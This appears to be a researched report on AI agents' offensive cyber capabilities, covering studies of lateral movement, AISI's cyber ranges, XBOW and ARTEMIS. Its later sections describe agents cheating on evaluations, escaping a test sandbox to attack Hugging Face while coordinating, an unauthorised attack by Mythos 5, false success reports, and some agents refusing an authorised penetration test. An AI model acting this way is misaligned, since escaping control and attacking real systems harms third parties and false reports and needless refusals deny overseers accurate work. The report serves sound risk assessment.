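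The researchers also tested having Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, carry out attack tasks itself rather than leaving that to conventional software. When it planned the attack and carried out all five kinds of task, it failed in all three networks. When it took over only lateral movement and conventional software did the rest, it succeeded in all three. The researchers judged it promising at every kind of task except searching a compromised machine for information, which includes finding credentials.

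The planning still had weaknesses. Incalmo failed in three networks where it had to scan from inside as well as outside, and the researchers suspect that the models did not consider that scan results can depend on where the scan is run. This is basic to lateral movement, since intruders take over a machine partly to see what it can reach. In other runs, the model stopped after reaching one goal, although Incalmo could have listed further routes. A smaller model infected the same 15 web servers twice, which wasted 35 minutes.

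*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) objects that separate software in Incalmo writes the commands and handles the errors, so the experiment can't show whether an agent could do this itself on a real network. The objection is fair and limits what can be concluded from the 37 successes. The software could only use methods that people had put into it, and the researchers who built it also built the networks. But an attacker can divide the work in the same way. GTG-1002's operators connected ready-made tools to Claude before their campaign began, and for such a group Incalmo is the more realistic test.

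### Cochise: starting inside Active Directory

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested agents in an Active Directory network with a program called Cochise. Unlike Incalmo, Cochise lets the model run any command. One part of the program plans and another carries out the plan.

The experiment leaves out initial access. *Cochise* (2026), a later paper on the software, explains that the agent starts with control of one Linux machine inside the network. Security testers call this an assumed breach. The agent's task is to map the Active Directory domains and take them over. The network, GOAD, is a practice environment that other people built to train human testers.

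Happe and Cito compared five models, and Cochise compromised accounts without human help. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes Cochise as the first fully autonomous system to do so on GOAD. Compromising an account is progress in an intrusion, but the account may have few rights, so the attacker can still be far from controlling a domain.

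Cochise's agents made some progress, while the models in the first Incalmo tests, which also wrote their own commands, achieved almost nothing. This may be partly because Cochise's agents started inside the network, while the Incalmo models had to break in. GOAD is also a well-known public practice network. Singer and colleagues suspect that models do well on public hacking puzzles partly because the solutions are in their training data, and the same could be true of GOAD.

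The agents had two main weaknesses. They went "down rabbit holes", spending their effort on approaches that weren't working, and information got lost between the planner and the executor, which ran the commands. For example, if the executor finds a password but leaves it out of its report, the planner can't use it. Incalmo's database addresses the second weakness.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation* identifies another problem with agents of this kind: the same model plans the attack, carries it out and decides whether it worked. GTG-1002's operators had this problem when Claude reported credentials that did not work.

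### Autonomous Adversary: who writes the plan

Mamun and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor, measured how much agents depend on a human plan. They did the work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Each agent started after initial access to a Windows network with Active Directory, wrote its own commands, and ran in one of three modes.

- **Expert-planned.** A person gives the agent an ordered list of tasks and states what would prove that each has succeeded.
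- **Self-planned.** The agent receives the objective and some facts about the network, and writes its own list.
- **Fully autonomous.** The agent receives only the objective and what it can find out from its first machine.

In the simpler of two scenarios, the agent had to harvest an administrator's credentials and use them to read a protected file on another machine. The harder one required several moves, first to a workstation and then to a domain controller. The table shows the tasks completed in each model's best run.

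| Model | Simple: autonomous | Simple: self-planned | Simple: expert-planned | Hard: autonomous | Hard: self-planned | Hard: expert-planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16/20 | 10/20 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 4/20 | 6/10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5/20 | 19/20 | 9/9 | 7/20 | 8/20 | 6/10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2/10 | 6/13 | 9/9 | 3/16 | 2/15 | 5/10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4/11 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 3/11 | 2/11 | 4/10 |
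| DeepSeek V3.2 | No result | 2/10 | 1/9 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Three of the five models completed the simple scenario when given an expert's plan, taking 17 to 33 minutes and using 129,000 to 190,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Without the plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked for more than three hours and used about 1.25 million tokens.

The scores are hard to compare across modes, because an agent that writes its own plan also decides the number and difficulty of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16 out of 20 without obtaining the administrator's credentials or reaching the target. In its self-planned run, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to get the credentials that its plan called for but found another way to reach the protected file. A count of completed tasks doesn't capture that kind of recovery.

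Mamun and colleagues conclude that forming an abstract plan is often not the bottleneck, and that agents have more trouble executing and checking each step. Results from the harder scenario support this, since no model completed more than six of the ten tasks even with the expert's plan. But the expert wrote the plan knowing which kinds of file and shared folder would give access to the next machine, so much of the internal discovery was already done for the agents. The advantage of the expert-planned mode therefore comes partly from knowledge of the network that an attacker who has just broken in would not have.

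Failures involving credentials used the most tokens. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 15 attempts to obtain an administrator's credentials and used about 260,000 tokens on them, more than any of the successful expert-planned runs used in total. In another, it failed to find new credentials but carried on as if it had them. It tried an old administrator password on other machines, but the password didn't work there, and the run ended before reaching the target. Agents also struggled to keep a working connection to the right machine, and they often treated a weak sign of success, such as a command that ran without an error, as proof.

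The scoring is similarly weak because a second copy of the same model judged whether each task had succeeded. The researchers checked all its verdicts by hand in the expert-planned runs but report no such check for the other two modes. The figures are also the best of several runs, so they don't show how often the agents would achieve those results.

### AEGIS: two agents on an exercise network

The researchers designed most of these networks themselves. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a network that Singapore's armed forces use to train defenders. It had 46 machines, including 30 Windows workstations, in four compartments. Experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack routes for a three-day exercise in 2025, and the researchers wanted to know whether AI could do this instead.

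The first tests used two existing agents, Cochise and the general coding agent OpenHands, both with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had three runs lasting two to five and a half hours. Both found machines, services and possible flaws in every run, but neither reached lateral movement.

Cochise never gained initial access. It rejected one exploit without trying it because the version number didn't seem to match, and it kept returning to minor flaws on the web server instead of looking at other machines. This failure is weak evidence about its ability to move laterally, because Happe and Cito had designed it to start inside a network.

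OpenHands broke in on all three runs, but its connection failed eight times in total. After each failure, it repeated the break-in and went back to exploring, whereas a skilled tester would first have set up a more stable connection. It also scanned only one part of the internal network, so it missed machines it might have moved to.

Tung and colleagues describe these as failures of judgement. The agents remembered what they had found, which earlier models often did not, but they made assumptions they should have tested, and they reacted to problems they could have prevented. The researchers compared the agents with their own view of what an expert would have done, and did not give human testers the same task. Technical faults in the exercise network also ended the runs, so the agents might have got further with more time.

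The researchers' own system, AEGIS, avoids most of these problems because it has full access to every machine. It lists the installed software, finds possible exploits and tests each one separately before combining them into a route. It confirms that an exploit worked by checking the target for a file the agent should have created, rather than relying on the model's report. Tung and colleagues report that preparing a scenario took days instead of months, and that trainees rated the resulting attacks about as highly as human-written ones. AEGIS is useful for running exercises, but an outside attacker would have none of this access. The system also shows how much easier the task becomes when the agent doesn't have to discover the internal network itself.

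### "The Last Ones": a 32-step attack

AISI's range, "The Last Ones", makes it possible to track progress from one model to the next. It simulates a company with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The agent starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance inside the network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

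AISI wrote in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete an average of 16 of the range's 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 later also finished it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six.

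Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be chance. The progress since 2024 is far too large to be due to chance.

A model's results depend heavily on how many tokens it may use. AISI gave recent models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. It gave GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, only 10 million, so final results for the oldest and newest models are not directly comparable, and some of the improvement comes from the larger budget. An attempt at the full budget cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, much less than 20 hours of an expert's time, but neither model completed the attack.

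AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Anthropic's models with two Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI warns that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a plan that has grown too long. A defender would want to know which, because a person could help an agent past one difficult step much more easily than manage a whole attack for it.

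A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems like the one in Ukraine in 2015. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure does not show whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

The results for downloadable models matter because no AI provider can monitor an attacker who runs one privately. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the leading closed models on AISI's separate hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on the range. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, but if small errors add up, the gap should be larger on the longer task. GLM-5.2 also cost less, at about $46 per attempt, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19.

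### What simulated networks leave out

None of these experiments included a defender who tried to stop the agent. Singer and colleagues left defenders out deliberately. Mamun and colleagues' network had security software, but the first step of the plan for the simple scenario was to switch it off. They did not measure whether anyone would have noticed, though they point out that the agents left traces that ordinary monitoring tools are built to detect.

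A failed attempt in a cyber range wastes only time and tokens, but on a real network it may set off an alarm. If Norlake's security staff had a 5% chance of noticing each attempt to harvest an administrator's credentials, an agent that tried 15 times, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, would have a 54% chance of being caught. OpenHands broke in again whenever it lost its connection, which would be risky for the same reason. AISI does not penalise its agents for actions that would trigger alerts, so the agents have no incentive to avoid such actions. An agent might behave more quietly if instructed to, but these experiments did not test that.

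Designers also make sure that a range can be beaten. AISI's experts arranged the flaws in "The Last Ones" as a chain in which each step leads to the next. A real network may have no route from the first machine to anything valuable, and an intruder can't tell this in advance. Persistence is therefore a better strategy in a range than on a real network, where it may be better to give up, as the FortiGate intruder did.

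Real networks also have faults that nobody planned. These experiments came close to this only by accident, when downloads failed or connections dropped. Claude Opus 4.5 found a way round one such failure, while OpenHands met the same problem eight times without changing its approach. The difference may be due to the models, the frameworks or the type of fault, but there were too few of these accidents to tell which.

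Other features of the experiments make agents look weaker than they might be if an attacker used them. Incalmo's runs ended after 75 minutes. Most agents worked without human help, whereas a criminal could correct a bad plan or supply a missing password. An attacker can also choose among thousands of organisations and needs only a few with weak defences. AISI judged Mythos Preview at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks on its own once somebody had given it access, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The real intrusions that Unit 42 described in November 2026 fit that judgement, because people broke in first and agents then moved between machines.

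AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It will also have to check how models complete their attacks, because a finished attack does not prove that the model followed the intended route. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Containment has also failed. During a routine test later that year, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, and in October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack.

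## AI penetration testers on live systems

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before an intruder does. In a bug bounty programme, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays them for the ones they report. By 2025 AI agents were doing both kinds of work on real networks and websites.

Live systems include things that cyber ranges leave out, such as machines of very different ages and forgotten settings. But an authorised test avoids much of the difficulty of a real attack, because the tester doesn't need to hide and won't lose access when someone notices the scanning. Testers are also limited to an agreed list of systems and often aren't allowed to deceive staff, so an authorised agent may have to find a technical flaw where an attacker could send a phishing email.

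### XBOW on HackerOne

The company XBOW sells an AI penetration tester of the same name. It entered the system in programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other organisations. On 26 June 2025, *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* (Abdullahi, 2025) reported that XBOW had reached first place in the US ranking. By August, the company was also claiming first place in the global ranking (Waisman, *XBOW on HackerOne*, 2025). The system attacked running websites from outside, without the source code that the AI Cyber Challenge systems had.

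Most of what is known about the results comes from XBOW's own account, *The Road to Top 1*. XBOW says it submitted nearly 1,060 reports, though the outcomes it lists add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Accepted, not resolved | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 20% |
| "Informative" | 209 | 20% |
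| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

The organisations had therefore accepted 433 reports, or 41% of the total and 49% of those they had decided on. These figures contradict the company's claim, in the same post, that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue. The system probably found more than 433 real flaws, though, because a duplicate is usually a real flaw that somebody else reported first. The company also says many "informative" reports concerned kinds of flaw that a programme's rules excluded. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a total of 285 vulnerabilities but does not explain what it counted.

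According to XBOW, programme owners rated 54 of the reports from the previous 90 days as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low. These 885 rated reports far outnumber the 591 that owners had accepted or not yet decided on. Unless the two sets of figures cover different submissions, nearly 300 of the rated reports were duplicates or were not accepted as flaws needing action, so it is unclear how many of the 54 critical reports described new, real flaws.

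### What people did for XBOW

People decided that XBOW would compete on HackerOne, limited its search to particular kinds of flaw and set the criteria for selecting targets. They also built software for large-scale external reconnaissance, to choose among hundreds of thousands of possible targets. Language models, with some manual correction, read each programme's rules to identify the web addresses it covered. This did not always work, and one programme removed XBOW because it banned automatic scanners. A scoring system then ranked the sites by signals such as login forms, the technology they used and how much of each site the system could reach. It also grouped near-identical sites so that XBOW did not waste effort on copies.

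XBOW then looked for flaws, and separate programs called validators checked each one. For example, to confirm a flaw that lets an outsider run code in a visitor's browser, a validator opened the page in a browser to test whether the code ran. The company says some validators use a language model. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, prefers conventional checks. NYU quotes him as saying there are good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

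XBOW's security team reviewed all the findings before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. The company calls the findings "fully automated", which may fairly describe how the system found the flaws, but the acceptance rate measures the system and its human reviewers together. XBOW does not say how many findings the reviewers held back, so outsiders can't work out how often the system was wrong.

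### Why first place does not measure depth

XBOW can scan thousands of web applications at once. Suppose a researcher spends three months finding one route from a public website to a payroll database, while XBOW finds 300 medium-severity flaws on 300 sites. A ranking that adds up points across reports is likely to favour XBOW, although the researcher has come closer to carrying out an intrusion. Two-thirds of the ratings XBOW published were medium or low. The ranking also compared individual researchers with a company that had its own staff and computing budget. XBOW's one disadvantage was that it started without a backlog of reports from earlier quarters that could still earn points.

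Web flaws also involve little lateral movement. Many affect a single site or its visitors, and a bounty hunter normally stops after proving that the flaw exists. Some of the flaws XBOW found were more useful to an intruder, including remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the server, and a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks VPN product that affected more than 2,000 machines. Flaws like these can give an intruder initial access, but XBOW's account does not describe its system then mapping an internal network, harvesting credentials or reaching other machines. The HackerOne results are good evidence that AI can automate reconnaissance of websites and the search for a way in, but they provide almost no evidence about the later stages of an attack.

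### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of depth because it gave people and agents the same internal network, that of a large research university's computer science department. The network had about 8,000 machines, mostly running Unix-type systems, in 12 sections. Seven sections were open to the internet and five could be reached only through a VPN. The researchers gave every participant VPN access and a student-level account, so nobody had to break in to reach the internal sections.

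The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also tested six existing agent set-ups and their own agent framework, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model divides the work among sub-agents and writes instructions for each. A separate module tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours each and scored only the first ten hours. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other rotated the supervisor role among five models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

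Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity. The table shows some of the 15 participants that found anything.

| Rank | Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
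| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent (a research framework), Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and the MAPTA framework refused the task. Incalmo, which had reached at least one goal in most of its simulated networks, stalled in early reconnaissance. The researchers attribute this to its rigid sequence of tasks.

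ARTEMIS's second-place ranking is uncertain. It led the next professional by 5.2 points, less than the eight points that one critical finding earns for severity alone. It would have come third if ranked only on technical difficulty. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. They also report in an appendix that they designed a second version of the framework after studying how one of the best professionals had attacked this same network. That may have given ARTEMIS an advantage, although they don't say there whether the design used any knowledge specific to the network.

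The framework made a large difference on the university's network, where ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent with the same model, GPT-5. Part of the reason is probably persistence, since CyAgent ended its own run in just under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes. On Cybench, a set of standard hacking puzzles, ARTEMIS and CyAgent did about equally well with GPT-5, solving 48.6% and 45.9%. Puzzle scores were therefore a poor guide to performance on a live network, much as AISI found with its simulated one.

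### What the agents cost, and how often they were wrong

The ARTEMIS version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 an hour that the paper's abstract gives for a professional. The abstract compares that $60 with $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants", but $18 was the hourly cost of the version that came seventh.

A rough cost per valid finding is more informative. If ARTEMIS's costs accrued at a steady rate, ten hours' work cost about $66 per valid finding for the mixed-model version and $30 for the GPT-5 version. At $60 an hour, the ten professionals together would have cost about $87 per valid finding, and the best of them $46, though this person had done a lot of reconnaissance before the test machine was ready. These figures count trivial and critical flaws equally. They exclude the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times and could stop them.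 They also exclude the overheads of employing a professional, because the $60 rate is based on an average salary.

The professionals were far more accurate. They submitted 71 reports, of which one was invalid and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were invalid and one was a duplicate, even though ARTEMIS had tried to reproduce each finding before submitting it. In one case it reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had returned a code that normally means success but had sent the agent back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

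### Parallel scanning and missed leads

ARTEMIS did better than people at following up many scan results at once. When a scan turned up something promising, ARTEMIS started a sub-agent to investigate and kept scanning, with up to eight sub-agents working at a time. One of the best professionals noticed a directory server that deserved a closer look but never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS started work immediately when it found the same kind of server.

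Working only with text sometimes helped ARTEMIS too. Six of the ten professionals found a flaw in a modern server's management page. An older server had the same flaw, but current browsers wouldn't open its page and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they didn't use a browser.

The human professionals did better than ARTEMIS on graphical interfaces. Eight of them found that they could take control of Windows machines through a remote-control web page, one of the most serious weaknesses in the network. ARTEMIS had trouble using the page, so it searched online for known flaws in the product, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on without recognising the serious weakness.

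To find out whether ARTEMIS lacked the skill or had missed the clues, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found. It found each of the four at least once. With the fullest hints it found three, and when told only which machine to examine it found one. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a flaw than exploiting it. The test was small, with one attempt at each level of hint, and the paper's text and table disagree about which hints led to the remote-control flaw. Mamun and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their simulated network, where agents struggled to carry out an expert's plan. The tasks may explain the difference, because a single flaw on one machine often takes a few commands to exploit, whereas moving through a network requires many steps that depend on one another.

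### How far the agents got beyond a first foothold

The professionals got into machines through weak passwords and outdated software, then moved laterally, using the credentials they found to reach other machines and gain more rights. Lin and colleagues describe no confirmed case of an agent doing the same. They write that the best professionals were more likely to extend their access after finding a flaw, while ARTEMIS tended to submit its finding immediately and look for another.

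The list of findings supports this. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS had only two invalid reports, and they were the two that most clearly claimed it had gone further. In one, it reported reaching a database through a shared folder, and in the other, using the same credentials on several systems. A professional also reported reused credentials, and that report was valid. One of ARTEMIS's valid reports described how an attacker could gain lasting administrator rights through a shared folder, but the agent may not have taken that route itself.

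This doesn't prove that ARTEMIS couldn't move laterally. The researchers had told it to find, exploit and record as many flaws as it could, and each flaw earned points. An agent that spent five hours getting from one machine to an important server might have scored less than one that reported five separate flaws. A test of lateral movement would need to name a target deep in the network and reward reaching it, as the cyber ranges do.

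The study also did not test whether agents could avoid detection. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Parallel scanning is noisy, so real defenders might have stopped ARTEMIS well before ten hours had passed. The study is also limited by its models, which all date from 2025 or earlier, before any model had completed AISI's 32-step range.

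### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents using newer models broke into the live network of the AI platform Hugging Face without permission. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a specified program, when they escaped their isolated test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

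Many of the agents' tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat and chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host useful material. OpenAI stresses that they wanted to look up solutions. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated separately and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task, and some assigned work to others.

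OpenAI's technical report says that the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, and harvested credentials for other services. Hugging Face had independently reported privilege escalation and lateral movement before anyone knew whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The evidence is unusually strong because it includes both the agents' reasoning and the victim's records. The outside investigation had limited independence because OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information. The investigation also relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to analyse the transcripts.

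The incident shows that agents can choose a target without a person selecting it. People had set the goal of passing the test, and the agents picked a real company to attack in order to achieve it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack did nothing for the agents' scores, because they had already worked out how to produce the answers and could have submitted them. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got the answers. The operation was also very different from an ordinary criminal's. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, and about 95% of those that took part in the attack ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.
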